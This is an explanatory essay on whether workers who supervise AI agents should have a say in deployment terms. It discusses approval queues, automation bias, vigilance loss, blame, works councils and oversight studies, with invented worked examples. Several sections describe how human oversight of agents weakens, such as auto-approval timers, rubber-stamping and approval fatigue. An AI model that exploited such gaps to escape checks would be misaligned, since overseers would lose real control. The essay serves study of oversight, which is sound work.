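# Should workers who supervise AI agents help set the terms of deployment?

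## Who supervises AI agents and what a say in deployment means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing records or running software. Companies that use agents often assign employees to watch, approve, correct or stop what the agents do. These employees are called agent supervisors, though the title implies no authority over other people. The terms of deployment are the decisions about how a company uses an agent, such as what the agent may do, how closely people check it and who may stop it. Supervisors work under these decisions every day but seldom make them. Whether supervisors should help make them, and whether that would make agents safer, are questions for labour relations as much as for AI safety. Very little research addresses these questions directly, so most of the evidence comes from older kinds of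 automation and worker representation.

### A shift approving refunds

A customer service worker at an invented online shop handles refunds that an AI agent proposes. The controls are those of a real product from ASAPP, which sells software for contact centres. A customer writes that a coat arrived torn, and the agent looks up the order and works out a refund of $180. The shop has configured the agent to bring in a person before financial transactions, so the software opens a ticket and sends it to a queue. If no worker takes the ticket within 60 seconds, the conversation goes to a colleague who deals with the customer directly. The worker who takes it sees the transcript, a summary of what the customer wants, the customer's account details and a timer. She can answer, ask for more information or pass the conversation on. If she doesn't answer within 300 seconds, the software passes it on.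 She may have several such conversations open at once.

A stricter setting, described in ASAPP's *Approver Mode*, holds each of the agent's messages until a worker accepts or edits it. The worker can also transfer the conversation or close the ticket. If the worker is inactive, though, the system approves the message automatically after 30 seconds. ASAPP promises that customers "always receive a human-verified message", which cannot be true of messages approved this way.

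An administrator, not the worker, sets the timers and decides which tasks need full supervision. Some vendors require less oversight by default. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes new agents that execute every action immediately, without approval, unless the person configuring them requires it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, recommends rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether an action is reversible and how much money it involves. It advises sending large refunds to a person until confidence in the agent grows. Somebody has to judge when it has grown enough, and a worker who has read a thousand proposed refunds may judge differently from an engineer looking at an average. According to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), managers, vendors and technical teams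 usually decide what to automate and how far, often under pressure to improve efficiency.

Some supervisors have far more control. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. These developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. The refund worker only watches and reviews, and only for the cases that reach her queue. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, who deliberately recruited heavy users. The study therefore describes supervision that skilled people largely arrange for themselves.

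The terms of deployment fall under five headings. The examples below are invented.

| Term of deployment | Example from the refund job |
|---|---|
| Tasks and permissions | The agent may pay refunds up to $100 alone and must ask above that |
| Amount of review and staffing | Workers check every refund above $100 and one in twenty below it, with six workers on a shift |
| Power to stop the agent | Any worker may block a single refund, but only a manager may switch the agent off |
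| Reporting of errors | Workers enter wrong refunds in a log that the engineers read each week |
| Training and monitoring of supervisors | New workers get two days of training, and the employer records how long each one spends on a ticket |

### How the agent's authority changes the job

A worker may click approve without being the one who makes the decision. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems in their daily work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software assigned or steered the work. They asked who issued each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it failed. They compared the answers and identified three roles for the AI.

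In healthcare, the AI assisted doctors by flagging anomalies or suggesting diagnoses, and the doctors kept the final decision and the responsibility. They wanted help checking the output. One radiologist asked for warnings about conditions that might make the software less reliable, such as the slice thickness of a scan. Experts preferred short signals, while less experienced doctors needed fuller explanations they could learn from.

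In finance, underwriting software approved or refused loans, and bankers told applicants the decision. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one of them said. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters, where they judged from experience that the software had missed something. They had few ways to record the exception or change the result.

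Lee and colleagues call the last role "manager" because everyone came to expect people to follow the system's output. Scheduling software assigned shifts and stations at a restaurant chain; elsewhere, a recommendation became the team's starting point. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member wondered why one colleague was always at the bar, a pattern that no single day's schedule could explain. A supply chain analyst, by contrast, thought that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

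Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for the condition in which workers answer for outcomes that the AI now decides. The refund worker could end up in any of the three positions. Officially, the agent assists her. If her employer expects her to accept nearly everything and to justify each refusal in writing, the agent acts more like a manager, even though the button on her screen is the same. If the agent refuses refunds by itself and she takes the angry calls, it is an arbiter. To be useful, her say in deployment would have to cover what the screen shows and how long she has when the agent is an assistant, her power to make exceptions when it is a manager, and access to records across many workers and weeks when it is an arbiter.

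The study is small, and each role came almost entirely from one line of work, so it cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of an industry such as banking. The systems were diagnostic aids, loan software and scheduling tools, none of them an agent built on a language model. For AI agents, the three roles are therefore much more useful for asking who decides and who is accountable than for showing how supervisors fare.

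### The steps of oversight and how to measure them

For oversight to work, a supervisor has to examine the agent's action, recognise any error, and stop or report it. Then somebody has to correct the cause. A company can do some of these steps well and others poorly.

An employer can partly tell from a log whether a worker examined an action before approving it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends recording each approval with its time and the reviewer's identity. An employer who also records when the ticket opened can see how long the worker took, and whether she looked at the order history. Approval within two seconds suggests that she didn't examine the action, but a two-minute gap is little evidence that she did, since she may have been busy with another customer. Requiring more reviews doesn't guarantee more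 examination. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention.

To measure recognition, an employer or researcher can slip refunds known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the worker catches. They must also count the correct refunds she rejects, because a worker who rejected everything would score perfectly on the first count. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, shows up at this step or the one before. Recognizing an agent's mistake is harder than making a single yes-or-no check, because the mistake may have occurred several actions earlier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) concentrates on locating and defining such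 errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that much of the other experimental work on oversight relies on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. That leaves open how people perform in the seventh hour of a shift.

Stopping and reporting are harder to observe because they require knowing what a worker noticed but kept to herself. Comparing a confidential interview about the planted errors with the official log gives an estimate. Correction can be measured by the time from report to repair and by how often the same error returns. ASAPP uses workers' edits primarily to match the agent's tone to the company's brand, and treats frequent interventions as a hint that the task instructions need improving. A worker might therefore correct the same misread returns policy all week and mostly change the agent's tone.

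The share of errors that leads to a repair is the product of the rates at each step. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a worker examines 90 percent of wrong refunds, recognises 60 percent of those as wrong, and reports 80 percent of what she recognises, and that the company fixes the cause behind half of her reports. The share is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22 percent. Training that raised recognition to 90 percent would increase it to 32 percent. If the company instead fixed the cause behind 90 percent of reports, the share would reach 39 percent with no change in the worker's performance. A say over what happens to reports could therefore matter as much as a say over training or workload.

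### Degrees of formal voice

Workers have formal voice when a law, contract or written procedure guarantees them a say. A manager who asks the refund team for its opinion, but is free to stop asking next month, has not given it formal voice. The guarantee can be weak or strong, and the 30-second timer illustrates the differences.

The weakest form of say is information. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) defines it as giving employees' representatives data so that they can learn about a subject and examine it. For example, the shop tells them that messages go out after 30 seconds. Consultation adds dialogue, in which the representatives give an opinion, meet the employer and receive a response with reasons. Under the directive, consultation on substantial changes in work organisation should aim for agreement, but the employer can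 still keep the 30-second timer after hearing every objection. Under a right of consent, the employer cannot introduce the timer until the representatives agree or an outside body settles the dispute.

The OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, describes collective bargaining as negotiation between employers and workers' organisations over working conditions, which normally ends in a written agreement that binds both sides for a fixed time. A union might win a 90-second timer, or drop that demand in exchange for higher pay. Bargaining is therefore not simply a step above consent, because what it yields depends on the union's strength and on what its members care about most.

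Workers can have a say directly or through representatives. Direct participation means a regular, established dialogue between workers and managers, for instance in town hall meetings. Representative participation runs through union delegates, a council or other people whom the workers choose. The OECD says that the two are not substitutes, because representatives have legal rights and protections, including protection against dismissal and retaliation, that ordinary workers in a meeting lack. But representatives may not know the work first-hand. In a firm of 3,000 employees with 40 agent supervisors, a representative elected by all 3,000 may never have supervised an agent. An arrangement for agent supervisors would probably need some of each, because direct participation draws on the supervisors' own knowledge and representation makes that knowledge safer to use.

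Codetermination gives workers a share in governing the firm. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, distinguish two levels. At the top, workers elect part of the company board, usually 20 to 40 percent. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, though shareholders keep the casting vote except in large coal, iron and steel firms. Board members vote on strategy and on who becomes a senior manager. They could question a plan to replace most of a call centre's staff with AI agents, but they are unlikely to discuss a detail such as a timer.

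The timer belongs to the lower level, where the usual institution is the works council. Employees of a workplace elect the council, which has legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. In Germany, workers can have one in any establishment with at least five employees. Jäger and colleagues list working hours, performance-related pay and the introduction of technology that monitors productivity among the decisions in which German councils take part. The monitoring item is relevant to agent supervision because the log that shows whether a worker examined a refund also shows how fast she works. Councils are in principle separate from unions, and their relationship with management is meant to be cooperative, while collective bargaining is adversarial. The separation is less clear in the Nordic countries, where local union representatives hold the codetermination rights.

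In participatory design, workers develop a system together with its designers and share in the design decisions. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), the approach grew out of projects between researchers and Scandinavian trade unions in the late 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their jobs less skilled. Its central idea is mutual learning, in which designers learn how the work is done and workers learn what the technology could do. Elmqvist and colleagues see little room for this in the training of the largest AI models and much more in the systems that companies build on top of them, where a refund agent gets its instructions and limits. They also cite research showing that most participation in AI comes after developers have made the core decisions. Unless a contract or law protects the collaboration, the company can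 end it at any time.

### Fewer harms, better supervision, more reports

Giving supervisors a say in deployment might reduce harms, improve supervision or improve error reporting, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Harms are bad outcomes for customers, the company or third parties, such as refunds paid to fraudsters, honest claims refused or private data sent to the wrong person. Supervision improves when supervisors succeed more often at the steps of oversight. Error reporting improves when workers file more or better reports. A company could reduce harms by lowering the agent's refund limit, even if its supervisors were no more attentive than before. Supervisors could also become more attentive and report more errors without any fall in harms, because nobody fixed the causes.

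Reports are the easiest of the three to count and to misread. The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that workers recognise and the share of recognised errors that they report. Suppose the refund agent makes 50 errors in a month. Workers recognise 40 percent of them, or 20, and report half of those, or 10. The company then gives the team more time per ticket and introduces protected reporting, a scheme that shields workers who report their own or others' errors from punishment under stated conditions. The next month the agent makes 40 errors, and workers recognise 28 and report 21. Reports have more than doubled, even though the agent made fewer errors and the number that workers failed to recognise fell from 30 to 12.

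A much worse agent could also produce the same 21 reports. If it made 105 errors and workers kept their old habits, they would again recognise 40 percent of the errors and report half of those. Distinguishing the two months requires more than the count, such as an audit in which people who do not know the original decisions recheck a random sample of refunds. Their estimate of the errors would not depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

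Even a good audit leaves open what caused the improvement, because companies that choose to give workers a say may be better run in other ways. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a law, a size threshold or a vote determines which workplaces give workers a say.

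## Why a say might improve supervision, and why it might not

### What supervisors know and what they dare to report

In the invented example, a worker who reads the agent's proposed refunds all day may notice faults that managers miss, such as that it misjudges photographs of torn linings or gives way whenever a customer mentions a lawyer. That knowledge would help whoever sets the refund limit. But knowing about a fault doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down after maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks and that the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

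A manager can collect some of this knowledge by asking the team or reading the log, without guaranteeing workers a say. But AIhub, a website about AI research, describes "ghost" workers who correct AI systems and whose error reports count as training signals, not as professional judgments. If the refund worker's correction were treated that way, it might improve the agent's next guess about a lining, but nobody would ask her whether the agent should be judging photographs at all.

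The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a problem, exit and voice. A diner with oversalted soup can go to another restaurant or tell the chef. Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, applied the distinction to jobs, where exit means quitting and voice means discussing with the employer what should change. Exit is a poor signal of problems with agent supervision, because a worker who quits over a 30-second timer takes her knowledge with her and the employer learns only that it has a vacancy. Freeman and Medoff add that a firm without a union responds mainly to the workers most likely to leave, who are generally younger, and can to some extent ignore older workers who are tied to it. In a refund team, those older workers may be the only people who remember how the shop decided claims before it started using the agent.

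Freeman and Medoff give two reasons why voice at work has to be collective. The first is that safety, lighting and the speed of a production line affect everyone, so each worker is tempted to let somebody else complain. A longer timer would help all six people on a shift, even if only one of them had asked for it. The second is that workers are afraid to protest because their employer can fire them for it. Freeman and Medoff therefore treat protection from dismissal as a precondition for effective voice, and note that American courts then protected workers only when they acted together. At the time, 99 percent of major American union contracts had a procedure for filing grievances and 95 percent provided for arbitration, while few nonunion firms had anything comparable.

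Workers who supervise AI agents have a particular reason not to report errors. A worker who reports a bad refund that she approved yesterday is also reporting her own mistake. Her employer can promise not to punish her, but she cannot check how managers use the reports. Employers often rely on unwritten promises of future pay and promotion, and in a theory that Jäger and colleagues describe, workers believe these promises more readily when they help govern the firm. The same could hold for a promise not to punish workers for reporting errors, provided that their representatives can see how managers use the reports and object when a manager breaks the promise. The representatives would still find it hard to stop a team leader from quietly giving the worst shifts to someone who reported an error.

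Whether a say improves supervision also depends on how managers respond. Freeman and Medoff argue that a union can improve a firm's performance if managers use bargaining to learn about the workplace, but can damage it if managers react with hostility.

### Blame without control

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot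 returned control to the pilots. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed.

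The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after highly publicised accidents. A wrongly refused refund is unlikely to make the news, but the log links it to a worker's name straight away, which may have the same effect inside a company as publicity.

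Elish's own example from the age of AI was a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The case was still unresolved in 2019. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the driver received three years' supervised probation and the company faced no criminal charges. Police said the driver was streaming a television show; her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause. It also faulted Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers, and concluded that switching off the car's automatic emergency braking had increased the risk. The defence argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car. Uber, not the driver, had decided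 the braking and crew size, which are both terms of deployment.

People who work with AI may get more of the blame for a mistake even when nobody knows what went wrong. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 1,801 participants considered a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, such as discrimination against applicants. The scenario gave no reason to blame either member. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned a human member about 7 to 14 points more responsibility if the other member was an AI system than if it was a person. They apparently did this because they thought the AI was less free to act otherwise, and they did it even when they imagined being that human member. The cases were imagined, so the results show how people tend to judge, not how employers or courts behave. JOLT Digest,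 an online publication of a Harvard law journal, describes a similar pattern in real offices, where social workers are often the first to be blamed for biased results from predictive algorithms.

One argument is that supervisors who will answer for an agent's failures should have some control over the conditions that produce them. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* asks whether such workers have the training to interpret a system's results and the right to reject them. A company could instead remove the mismatch between blame and control by taking all the blame itself, but it might then lose a benefit of accountability. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that holding study participants accountable for their performance or accuracy lowered automation bias. It seems sensible to hold the refund worker accountable for opening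 the order history, which she controls, but not for an approval triggered by a timer.

A say could also make her position worse. Once her representatives have agreed to a 90-second timer, a manager can point to their signatures after the next costly mistake. An agreement would need to record who decided each term and what the supervisors had warned about.

### A claim that does not depend on results

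Someone could think supervisors should have a say even if it does nothing for safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* separates intrinsic arguments for democracy at work from instrumental ones, which appeal to its effects. A common intrinsic argument is that people who must obey rules are entitled to help make them, in a firm as in a state. Critics reply that employees choose their employer and can leave, whereas most people are born into their state and can emigrate only with great difficulty. They add that employers, unlike states, may not use physical force. The point about leaving is stronger for a sought-after engineer than for a call centre worker in a town with one call centre.

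*Workplace democracy* adds the worker's relation to the rest of society. Through a firm, workers affect people outside it, and a say gives them some control over how. This fits the refund worker rather well, because if the agent wrongly refuses honest claims and she has to deliver the refusals, she takes part in a wrong she can't prevent. AIhub calls the harm this does to a person "moral injury".

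None of this settles how much say supervisors should have. They might have a moral claim to be heard but not to block a change, especially one that would protect customers. Because that claim doesn't rest on accident figures, disappointing figures wouldn't refute it. But even a strong moral claim isn't evidence that giving supervisors a say would make agents safer.

### Jobs, delays and people without a seat

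Critics of unions, whose position Freeman and Medoff call the "monopoly" view, complain that unions win contract terms that require unnecessary work. An agent supervisor has a job because the agent needs checking, which gives her a reason to keep finding it unreliable. If audits found almost no errors in refunds below $50, her team might still insist on approving every one, which would waste money and add to approval fatigue. Employers, however, are tempted to call the agent reliable as soon as that saves wages, so leaving the decision to them doesn't make it neutral. Both sides could agree beforehand that checking will fall once independent audits show an error rate below a fixed level, and that the company will find other work for the reviewers it no longer needs. They would still argue about the level, but they would do so before either knew the audit results.

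Investors raise a related worry, which economists call hold-up. After a company has paid to connect an agent to its systems, worker representatives could refuse to let the agent start until workers received a share of the savings, and a company that expected this might never invest. Critics of codetermination add that firms would adopt it voluntarily if it were worth having. Jäger and colleagues list several answers, including that employers may refuse to give up power that wins them a larger share, even if sharing it would increase the total, and that a firm acting alone may suffer a disadvantage that would disappear if every firm did the same. For example, a shop might be at a disadvantage if it staffed its refund queue more generously than its competitors.

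The objection about delay is harder to answer, because negotiations that hold up a reckless rollout can also hold up a repair. If an agent makes 20 harmful errors a month and talks about a fix take six weeks, customers suffer about 30 errors in the meantime. The parties can avoid most of this if managers may restrict the agent at once and discuss it afterwards, but must negotiate before they loosen its limits. This rule works for a lower refund limit or an emergency stop. It works less well for a new version of the agent that fixes one kind of error but may introduce others, or for a safety measure that also records everything the supervisors do. Somebody would have to decide quickly whether such a change needed negotiation first, and managers would be tempted to describe ordinary cost cuts as urgent repairs.

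Representatives may also lack the technical knowledge to judge a vendor's claims. A low average error rate can hide a serious problem with one type of refund, and a representative who doesn't ask about it may unknowingly approve a dangerous system. But many of the decisions are more about work than software. A representative can say that 30 seconds is too short to read a transcript without knowing how a language model is trained. For technical questions, representatives could hire an adviser, as managers already do when they lack the expertise. An adviser costs money, though, and one chosen and paid by either side may favor that side.

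The people an agent harms are often outside the company. Customers take no part when supervisors and managers negotiate, and the two parties could agree on terms that suit them both, such as a bonus for clearing the queue quickly. Supervisors hear customers' complaints and may share some of their interests, but customers didn't choose them and can't remove them. This is an objection to relying on supervisors alone. Customers are also left out when managers decide by themselves, and a regulator, an independent audit or a customer representative can work alongside a supervisors' council.

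Finally, an agreement can't increase people's capacity for attention. JOLT Digest describes the "vigilance decrement", in which people who passively watch a mostly reliable system disengage and look for stimulation. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally decreases as automation increases, that skills decline when automation takes over, and that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency. In the Uber crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but couldn't correctly classify her or predict her path.

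An agreement can reduce how much attention the work demands, for instance through shorter shifts, a second reviewer or fewer trivial approvals. Sometimes, though, a person shouldn't be the safeguard at all. Google's self-driving car programme decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a driver in difficult situations, and changed its focus. If a refund team reached the same conclusion about its work, it would be recommending that its own jobs be abolished, which would be difficult for any workers' council to do.

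### A model of monitoring under worker voice

Employers monitor supervisors too, through logs of how long they spend on each ticket. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) presents an economic model of what happens when workers have representation and an employer considers digital monitoring. In the model, an employer hires one worker, sets a wage, w, and decides whether to install monitoring. The worker then chooses a level of effort, e. The probability of good output is αe, where α is productivity. Effort burdens the worker by δe²/2, so the same effort feels harder when δ is higher. If output is poor, the employer catches and fires the worker with probability μ, leaving him with an outside income, w₀.

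Monitoring costs money to install and has three other effects. It increases μ, because shirking is easier to detect, which Burdin and colleagues call the disciplining effect. It increases α, because the employer can use the data to organise work. It also increases δ, because the worker dislikes being controlled and becomes less committed to the task or less trusting of the employer. Burdin and colleagues assume that representation weakens two of these effects. Representatives limit how far the employer can use the data to punish workers, so μ rises less, and they involve workers in introducing the technology, so δ rises less too. Burdin and colleagues also assume that representatives don't affect how the employer sets the wage, and that representation doesn't affect profits when there is no monitoring.

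For a given wage, these assumptions imply that the worker's best choice of effort is

e = αμ(w − w₀) / δ

Representation reduces μ, which lowers effort, and δ, which raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring without representation gives μ = 0.8 and δ = 2, so μ/δ is 0.4. If representation lowers μ to 0.6 and δ to 1.2, the ratio becomes 0.5 and effort rises by a quarter. If δ falls only to 1.8, the ratio is about 0.33 and effort falls by a sixth. The employer will also adjust the wage. Representation makes monitoring more attractive to the employer when the value of the output from the change in effort is at least as large as the change in expected wage payments.

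The theory doesn't settle whether a say improves supervision. Burdin and colleagues found somewhat more digital monitoring where workers had representation, using survey data from more than 21,000 European workplaces. That is evidence about employers' willingness to monitor, but it is weak evidence about how carefully people work.

In agent supervision, effort would mean examining each action carefully. If a council stopped managers from dismissing workers over ticket times, workers might accept the log more willingly and take more care, or a few might relax. The model has only one kind of effort, though, so it does not distinguish careful reading from time spent on a ticket. It also leaves out error reporting, which a weaker threat of dismissal would probably encourage.

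### From errors made to errors corrected

Giving supervisors a say could affect several steps of oversight at once, and the effects multiply. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful errors in a month. Supervisors examine 50 percent of them, recognise 60 percent of those they examine, and report 50 percent of those they recognise. The company corrects 70 percent of those reported. These numbers and the improvements in the table are invented.

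| Arrangement | Examined | Recognised | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Reporting rises to 90 percent | 10 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Examination rises to 80 percent | 16 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Both rise | 16 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

Better reporting alone adds 1.7 corrected errors and more examination alone adds 1.3, but together they add 3.9, because workers also become more likely to report the additional errors they find. A protected reporting scheme might produce the first improvement and extra staff the second. Each term of deployment has its own point of influence:

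| Term of deployment | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Tasks and permissions | The number of harmful errors the agent makes |
| Amount of review and staffing | The share examined and, through the time available, the share recognised |
| Power to stop the agent | How much harm follows after a worker recognises an error |
| Reporting of errors | The share reported and the share corrected |
| Training and monitoring of supervisors | The share recognised and, if workers fear the log, the share reported |

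Attention is limited, so if the company reaches 80 percent examination by making the same six workers read faster, recognition might drop from 60 to 40 percent. With reporting still at 50 percent, the company would then correct 2.2 errors, barely more than the original 2.1.

Restricting what the agent may do can leave fewer harmful errors uncorrected than improving supervision does. If a lower refund limit halved the harmful errors to 10 and nothing else changed, the company would correct about 1 and 9 would remain. With the original limit and both improvements in supervision, 14 would remain. Supervisors who could negotiate over staffing and reporting, but not over the agent's permissions, would have no say in the more effective change.

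## Studies of people supervising AI and other automation

People who check an automated system miss many of its errors, even when checking is their main job. The limits of human attention explain part of this. The rest depends on how much work the employer gives them, how long they have to do it and what else they must do at the same time. Supervisors could help set these terms of deployment.

### Bias, vigilance and skill

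Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers make the system wrong on purpose. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82 to 46 percent. A refund worker who sees the agent's proposal before she opens the customer's photograph is in a similar position to these radiologists.

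Loss of vigilance is a different problem, in which the supervisor fails to look. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the automation missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Other participants, who had nothing to do except watch the gauges, detected faults very well in both conditions. The National Transportation Safety Board cites the experiment in its report on the Uber crash.

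So the poor performance came from combining steady automation with other work, and an employer decides how much other work a supervisor has. A refund worker with four customer conversations open is more like the participants who were also steering. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, and the automation failed far more often than a company would accept from a refund agent. The NTSB summarises research finding that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rarer. J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, told CityLab (2018) that some older driving systems were safer because they were worse. Drivers using an early cruise control had to keep watching the road because it couldn't detect stationary cars.

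Skill fades more slowly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study did not randomly assign its 1,443 patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months, even though they were specialists who still did part of their work unaided, whereas a refund worker may never decide a claim by herself again.

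### Whether the person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but fairly clear margin of 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

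The comparison is strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refund agent decides 90 percent of claims correctly, a worker 80 percent, and the worker with the agent's advice 87 percent. The advice improves the worker's accuracy by seven points, but the shop would make fewer mistakes if the agent decided alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern where the AI outperformed people, while combinations tended to gain where people were better. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, the losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, and creative tasks looked more promising. Approving refunds is a decision task, and agents keep improving, so the finding is a problem for anyone who wants a person to check everything.

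But the meta-analysis is better evidence against indiscriminate checking than against supervision. Average accuracy weights all mistakes equally, while the shop might accept a few more wrongly refused coats if the worker also stopped the one payment a month that would have emptied an account. The experiments also ended before companies used agents widely, and getting advice on a single decision is simpler than finding the wrong step in a long chain of actions.

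### Treating the reviewer's success rate as a measurement

If people shouldn't check everything, somebody has to choose what they check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for making that choice and testing it before deployment. The work comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. In the simplest version, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts the confident answers and sends the others to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

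R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end with a correct result. The company picks the cheapest confidence threshold that reaches its target on one set of cases, then checks on a second set whether the result holds up.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of the development cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Choosing one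 of two similarly accurate agents over the other can therefore give supervisors about a third more cases to review.

No clinician reviewed those cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 0.9, and they acknowledge that this capped every system's reliability at 90 percent, however good its routing. They also calculate the lowest value of h at which each arrangement still passes. It is about 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4, so if reviewers resolved only 70 percent of their cases correctly, Sonnet 5 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail. The minimum for GPT-5.6-Luna was 0.89, so it could fail if fatigue made reviewers even slightly less accurate than assumed. The 90 percent assumption looks optimistic compared with the mammography results.

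The method lets a company measure h, which seems much the better option because h probably depends on the terms of deployment. Chatrath and colleagues note that h can change with the threshold, since the cases that reach people may be harder than average. It could also fall as workload rises. For example, a team might review 30 percent of refunds and get 90 percent of those right, while the agent gets 84 percent of the rest right, for an overall reliability of about 86 percent. Suppose a cautious manager then doubles the reviews to 60 percent without hiring anyone. The agent now keeps only easier cases and gets 90 percent of them right, but the hurried reviewers' accuracy drops to 70 percent, so overall reliability falls to 78 percent. The supervisors would probably notice the problem before it appeared in any report, which is a practical reason to consult them about review rates.

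### How supervision changes with use

Figures on how often people approve or stop agents come mostly from coding, where developers supervise agents they use themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act with fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which could be a sensible use of attention or the start of complacency. Counts of interruptions can't distinguish the two because they don't include errors nobody noticed. These developers could also choose their own settings, unlike the refund worker.

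*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by researchers at Hugging Face, an AI company, and Data & Society, a research institute, is more pessimistic. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. An automated system leaves people the rare and difficult cases but takes away the routine work that kept them ready for them.

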